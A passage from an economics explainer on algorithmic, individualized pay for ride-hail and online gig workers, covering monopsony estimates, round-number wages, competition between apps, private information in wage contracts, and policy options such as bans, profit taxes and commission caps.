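This driver loses $2.50 by losing the power to bargain and another $2 because the platform knows their limit. With driverless cars available, even a platform that can't tell drivers apart offers only $10. Two drivers accept, and the platform saves $3 on each compared with using a car, or $6 in total. Offering $8 would save it only $5, and offering $12 only $3. A cheap enough substitute can therefore push a driver's pay down to their limit even if the platform knows nothing about them personally.

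Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in some American cities, but their effect on pay depends on how often one is available. If one is available for one trip in ten, the average wage under equal bargaining falls only from $14.50 to $14.20. Drivers would keep most of their bargaining power at rush hour, when the driverless cars are busy, and in places those cars do not serve. Uber has about 1.5 million active drivers in the United States, so driverless cars could weaken drivers' bargaining power in one city long before they did so nationally.

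AI could also strengthen drivers' bargaining position. An agent that could bargain for a driver would move the driver towards the first row of the table. If it also found a rival offer of $13, the least the driver would accept would rise from $10 to $13, and the wage without driverless cars would be $16.

### How much power employers already have

Fisher (2025), in *Monopsony Power in the Gig Economy*, estimates that Uber's power over American drivers lowered their earnings by about 15%. The data come from around 2017, when Uber still paid drivers from a rate card, so this power did not depend on individualized pay.

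In Fisher's model, a driver's hourly pay is the price of an hour's ride times the driver's share of the fare times the proportion of working time spent carrying passengers. With a price of $43.59, a share of 66% and passengers in the car 51% of the time, the driver makes about $14.70 an hour before expenses. Fisher assumes that Uber chose its price and commission to maximize profit, and works backwards from those choices and Uber's pricing experiments to a labour supply elasticity of 4.27. At that elasticity, a worker gets 81% of what their output is worth under the earlier markdown formula.

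If Uber was taking less from drivers than it profitably could, perhaps to attract more of them, this method underestimates Uber's power. Uber did not become profitable as a company until 2023. Fisher attributes its earlier losses to other ventures, such as developing driverless cars, and argues that the losses had little to do with how Uber ran its American ride-hail business.

The estimate for online tasks is more extreme. In *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2020) found an elasticity of only about 0.1 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs such as filling in surveys. They found this both in a large set of posted tasks and in five experiments that randomized pay, even though workers on the site can apparently switch employers with little effort. At that elasticity, an employer who cuts pay by 10% would lose only about 1% of its workers.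 The markdown formula implies that employers who exploited this fully would pay just 9% of what the work is worth, but the elasticity does not show how fully employers actually exploit it.

### Round wages and unused power

Employers often do not calculate wages very precisely. In a 2016 American household survey, an hourly wage of exactly $10.00 was about 50 times as common as $9.90 or $10.10. Some people round their pay when answering a survey, but Dube, Manning and Naidu found a similar cluster in payroll records from Minnesota, Oregon and Washington (*Monopsony and Employer Mis-optimization Explain Why Wages Bunch at Round Numbers*).

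The researchers conclude that employers round wages for their own reasons, not because workers prefer round numbers. When they offered thousands of Mechanical Turk workers randomly chosen payments just above and below 10 cents, and later $1, acceptances did not jump at the round number. In Oregon's payroll records, they found no sudden change in workers' tendency to leave at $10.00 either. They also conclude that rounding is most common in small businesses, construction and firms that have adopted few modern management practices.

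Monopsony power reduces the profit an employer loses from this imprecision. If a worker produces $15 an hour and the labor supply elasticity is 2, at the low end of the researchers' estimates for Oregon, the most profitable wage is $10, and an employer who pays $10.50 loses less than 1% of its profit. If the worker produces $11 and the elasticity is 10, the most profitable wage is still $10, but an employer who pays $10.50 loses about 19%. Dube, Manning and Naidu estimate that employers who round wages lose between 1% and 5% of their profits.

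Better software could recover that money, sometimes by raising pay rather than cutting it. An employer whose most profitable wage is $9.70 pays too much at $10.00, while one whose most profitable wage is $10.30 pays too little. Round wages therefore show that employers forgo profit, but not that workers as a group benefit.

Hired.com, a recruitment website for technology workers, provides more direct evidence that employers do not individualize pay as much as they could. Companies on the site see candidates' profiles and send them salary offers. The average candidate is a software engineer who expects about $139,000. The profiles help predict which candidates will like which companies, so a company could offer less to the people most likely to want to work there.

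Roussille and Scuderi (2026), in *Bidding for Talent*, tested whether companies tailored their offers to how keen each candidate was on the company, and found that they did not. The companies still had considerable power over pay, with an average markdown of 19.5% from what a candidate's work was worth. Tailoring would have made the markdown 3 percentage points larger for the keenest candidates than for the least keen, a difference of about $5,000 a year for an engineer whose work is worth $170,000 a year.

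The effect of better AI depends on why these companies held back. Better software could remove the obstacle if it was the difficulty of estimating candidates' preferences, but not if it was the fear that colleagues would compare salaries and resent the differences. Such comparisons protect gig drivers less, because drivers rarely see one another's offers.

### How individual offers can raise pay

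So far, companies that know the lowest pay a worker will accept have used that information to pay less. But if several companies have it and all want the same worker, individualized offers can raise pay instead.

The argument comes from research on prices. *On the Strategic Choice of Spatial Price Policy* (Thisse and Vives, 1988) showed that two competing sellers will both choose to charge different customers different prices, even though both might make more money with uniform prices. *Personalized Pricing and Competition* (Rhodes and Zhou, 2024) explains the result with an example that also works for wages.

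Suppose a trip is worth $19 to each of two apps, and they share 120 drivers. The drivers who most prefer one app would need $6 more per trip to use the other, and the rest are spread evenly between these two extremes. If each app has to pay all its drivers the same, both pay $13 and get 60 drivers. Neither gains by paying 10 cents more, because that would attract one more driver, who brings in about $6 after pay, but would also add $6 to the pay of the other 60.

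With individual offers, an app can try to win over one driver without giving the others a raise. The app a driver likes less will bid up to $19, and the preferred app has to match that bid, minus whatever pay the driver would give up to use the preferred app.

| How much more the driver would need to switch from the preferred app | Uniform pay | Individual offers |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $13 | $19 |
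| $3 | $13 | $16 |
| $6 | $13 | $13 |

Average pay rises from $13 to $16, and no driver gets less than before. The apps' average profit on a trip falls from $6 to $3. Having to pay everyone the same wage protected drivers with low limits in the earlier one-platform example, but here it protects the apps from competing with each other.

This result depends on how much drivers care which app they use. If most of them barely care, competition has already raised the uniform rate, say to $16 instead of $13. With one such pattern of preferences, individual offers still raise average pay, to $17, but the quarter of drivers who most prefer one app get less than before.

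The argument also holds only if a rival is willing to hire the worker. Rhodes and Zhou find that personalized prices can hurt customers overall when many people would buy nothing at a uniform price. The ride-hail equivalent is a market where many potential drivers stay at home or would work for only one of the apps. That app then has no competitor for them and can pay them the least they would accept. CCIA, a technology industry association, uses the competition argument to defend personalized grocery prices and notes that nearly everyone buys groceries. But most people do not drive for Uber, so the argument is weaker for drivers' pay.

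Competition may also fail if only one company has the data. Rhodes and Zhou show that customers can do worse when some sellers personalize prices than when all or none do, which suggests that making a company share its data with rivals could sometimes help. An app that has recorded a driver's answers for five years has this advantage over one the driver has never used. The European Union's Platform Work Directive gives workers the right to move some of their data, which could narrow the gap.

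Even well-informed rivals may not compete hard if their software makes similar predictions. In *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing*, Jo, Creel and colleagues (2025) model companies whose algorithms learn from similar data or build on the same AI models. The more closely the companies' predictions match, the worse customers do. Companies may accept less accurate predictions to keep them similar to their rivals', without communicating. Competition over wages could weaken in the same way if employers rely on shared pay software.

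For ordinary jobs, one estimate suggests that workers benefit from keeping their preferences private. In *Private Preferences for Jobs and Labor Market Dynamics*, Malgieri and Souchier (2026) model a market in which employers can't see how much a worker likes a job but learn about it from the outside offers the worker turns down. Using French records, they estimate that wages are 4% higher on average than if employers could see these preferences, and up to 14% higher for workers a year into a job.

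Privacy also has drawbacks in their model. It weakens competition when an employer makes a counteroffer to keep someone, and some workers change jobs just to avoid revealing how much they like the one they have. Output is about 0.2% lower than in the most efficient arrangement, and unemployment is substantially higher than if employers knew everyone's preferences. If employers learned more about those preferences, employed workers could therefore lose while some unemployed people gain.

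### When private information blocks a better contract

Private information can also prevent employers from offering contracts that workers want. Suppose three people doing piecework produce $10, $14 and $18 an hour, and each would give up $1 an hour for the certainty of an hourly wage. They would accept hourly wages of at least $9, $13 and $17, respectively. An employer that can't tell them apart would lose money by offering $17, because all three would accept and they produce only $14 on average. An offer of $13 would also lose money, because it would attract the first two, who produce $12 on average. Only an offer that attracts just the least productive worker would be profitable. If the employer knew what each person could produce, it could offer all three an hourly wage.

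*Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts* (Herbst 2026) measured this problem in an experiment with online data-entry workers. Workers chose between a standard piece rate and an hourly wage that Herbst set at random. Before they started work, Herbst raised the hourly wage of some who had accepted a low one. He then compared workers who ended up with the same contract after seeing different offers, which separated the offers' effect on who accepted from any effect of hourly pay on effort.

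Hourly pay reduced output by 8.7%. Higher hourly offers also attracted more productive workers, as in the three-worker example. Herbst estimates that 55% of workers would be paid hourly if employers knew their reservation wages, but only 49% would be in a competitive market where employers didn't know them.

The loss is only about 5 cents per hour of work, or about 6 cents in a rougher calculation for ride-hail drivers. Fisher estimates that removing most of the effect of Uber's power over drivers would raise their pay by 14%, or about $2 an hour. The smaller figures measure a loss to everyone combined, while the $2 is a change in drivers' pay, but the comparison suggests that this kind of inefficiency is a weak reason to let a powerful platform learn more about its workers' limits. The extra trips in the five-driver example are a stronger reason.

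Platforms may also be able to offer drivers more certainty without personalizing their pay. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (2026) examines a change at Lyft that combined an earnings guarantee with more information about pay, and reports gains for both drivers and the platform. Drivers became more likely to accept high-margin trips, especially at busy times and places.

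### Policies and who pays for them

Dubal wants a ban that workers cannot sign away. In the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Algorithmic wage discrimination requires policy solutions that enforce predictability*, she leaves open whether it should cover all algorithmic pay per ride or only personalized pay, and whether a company could still offer the same bonuses to every worker. She argues that treating drivers as employees would not be enough, because a company could pay the legal minimum and still personalize everything above it.

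The wider ban would make pay more predictable, but it could also end useful adjustments, such as extra pay for a job that leaves the worker with a long journey back. The narrower ban would keep those adjustments, but pay would stay unpredictable.

Zephyr Teachout also favours a ban on individualized pay, but suggests limiting the ban to companies with a controlling market share. That fits the evidence on competition, since individualized pay is most dangerous when a worker has no good alternative. But market share is an imperfect guide to a worker's alternatives, because a driver may have an account with only one of several competing apps.

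Kala opposes a blanket ban because it could leave fewer drivers working and make passengers wait longer. She suggests taxing platforms' profits and sharing the money among workers, or making it easier for rival platforms to enter the market. In the five-driver example, a platform that knows every driver's limit could pay a $10 tax and still keep $4 more than it makes at a single rate. The drivers would share the $10, which is more than their $6 surplus at the single rate.

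The tax works only if the payment does not depend on accepting trips. If drivers received $2 for each completed trip, a driver who would otherwise take no less than $10 for a trip would accept $8 from the platform, and a platform that knew this would cut its offer by $2. The government would therefore have to decide who counts as a driver without rewarding each extra trip.

Fisher prefers to cap the platform's commission. In Fisher's model, lowering Uber's 2017 commission from 34% to about 19% would raise drivers' hourly pay by 14%, but Uber would also raise fares by almost half. Fisher writes that the share of time drivers spend carrying passengers would fall by two-thirds, but the other figures fit only if it fell to roughly two-thirds of its old level, from 51% to about 33%. Passengers would wait less for a pickup but pay much more for the ride.

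The same model predicts that a minimum wage for time carrying passengers would probably hurt drivers, because higher fares would mean fewer trips and more waiting. In New York, hourly pay rose after the city introduced such a minimum, but the city had also limited the number of vehicles. A commission cap doesn't necessarily prevent individualized pay. In the original five-driver table, the platform's overall share of fares was the same however much it knew about the drivers, so a cap on that share would affect all three cases equally.

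Platforms' main argument against strict rules is flexibility. Drivers value choosing their own hours, and variable pay can get more of them working when passengers need rides. This is a good reason to let pay vary with the trip and the time, but a much weaker reason to let it depend on a driver's past refusals, since drivers could still choose their hours if everyone saw the same offer.

The next table compares the policies with a market in which one platform individualizes pay freely.

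| Policy | Workers | Customers | Platform owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on different pay for the same job | Those with low limits gain, while some with high limits lose work | Probably wait longer | Lose |
| Tax on profits, shared among workers | Gain if the payment doesn't depend on trips | Little change | Lose the tax but keep profitable trips |
| Easier entry for rivals | Gain if rivals want to hire them | Probably gain from more choice | Existing owners lose and new ones gain |
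| Cap on commission | Gain in hourly pay, but wait more between trips | Pay more but wait less | Lose |

Without any of these policies, owners gain most from individualized pay. Workers with low limits lose most, while some with high limits find work. Customers gain if more drivers mean shorter waits or lower fares, as Kala finds for the United States, but platforms don't have to pass their savings on to them.

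Cheap driverless cars would change this comparison. Once a car can do the $19 trip for $13, a platform under a ban would still cut its uniform offer from $12 to $10. A $14 pay floor would protect nobody's job, because the platform would send all five trips to cars. A tax on profits would still raise money, but drivers who lost their work would benefit only if the scheme kept paying people who no longer drove.
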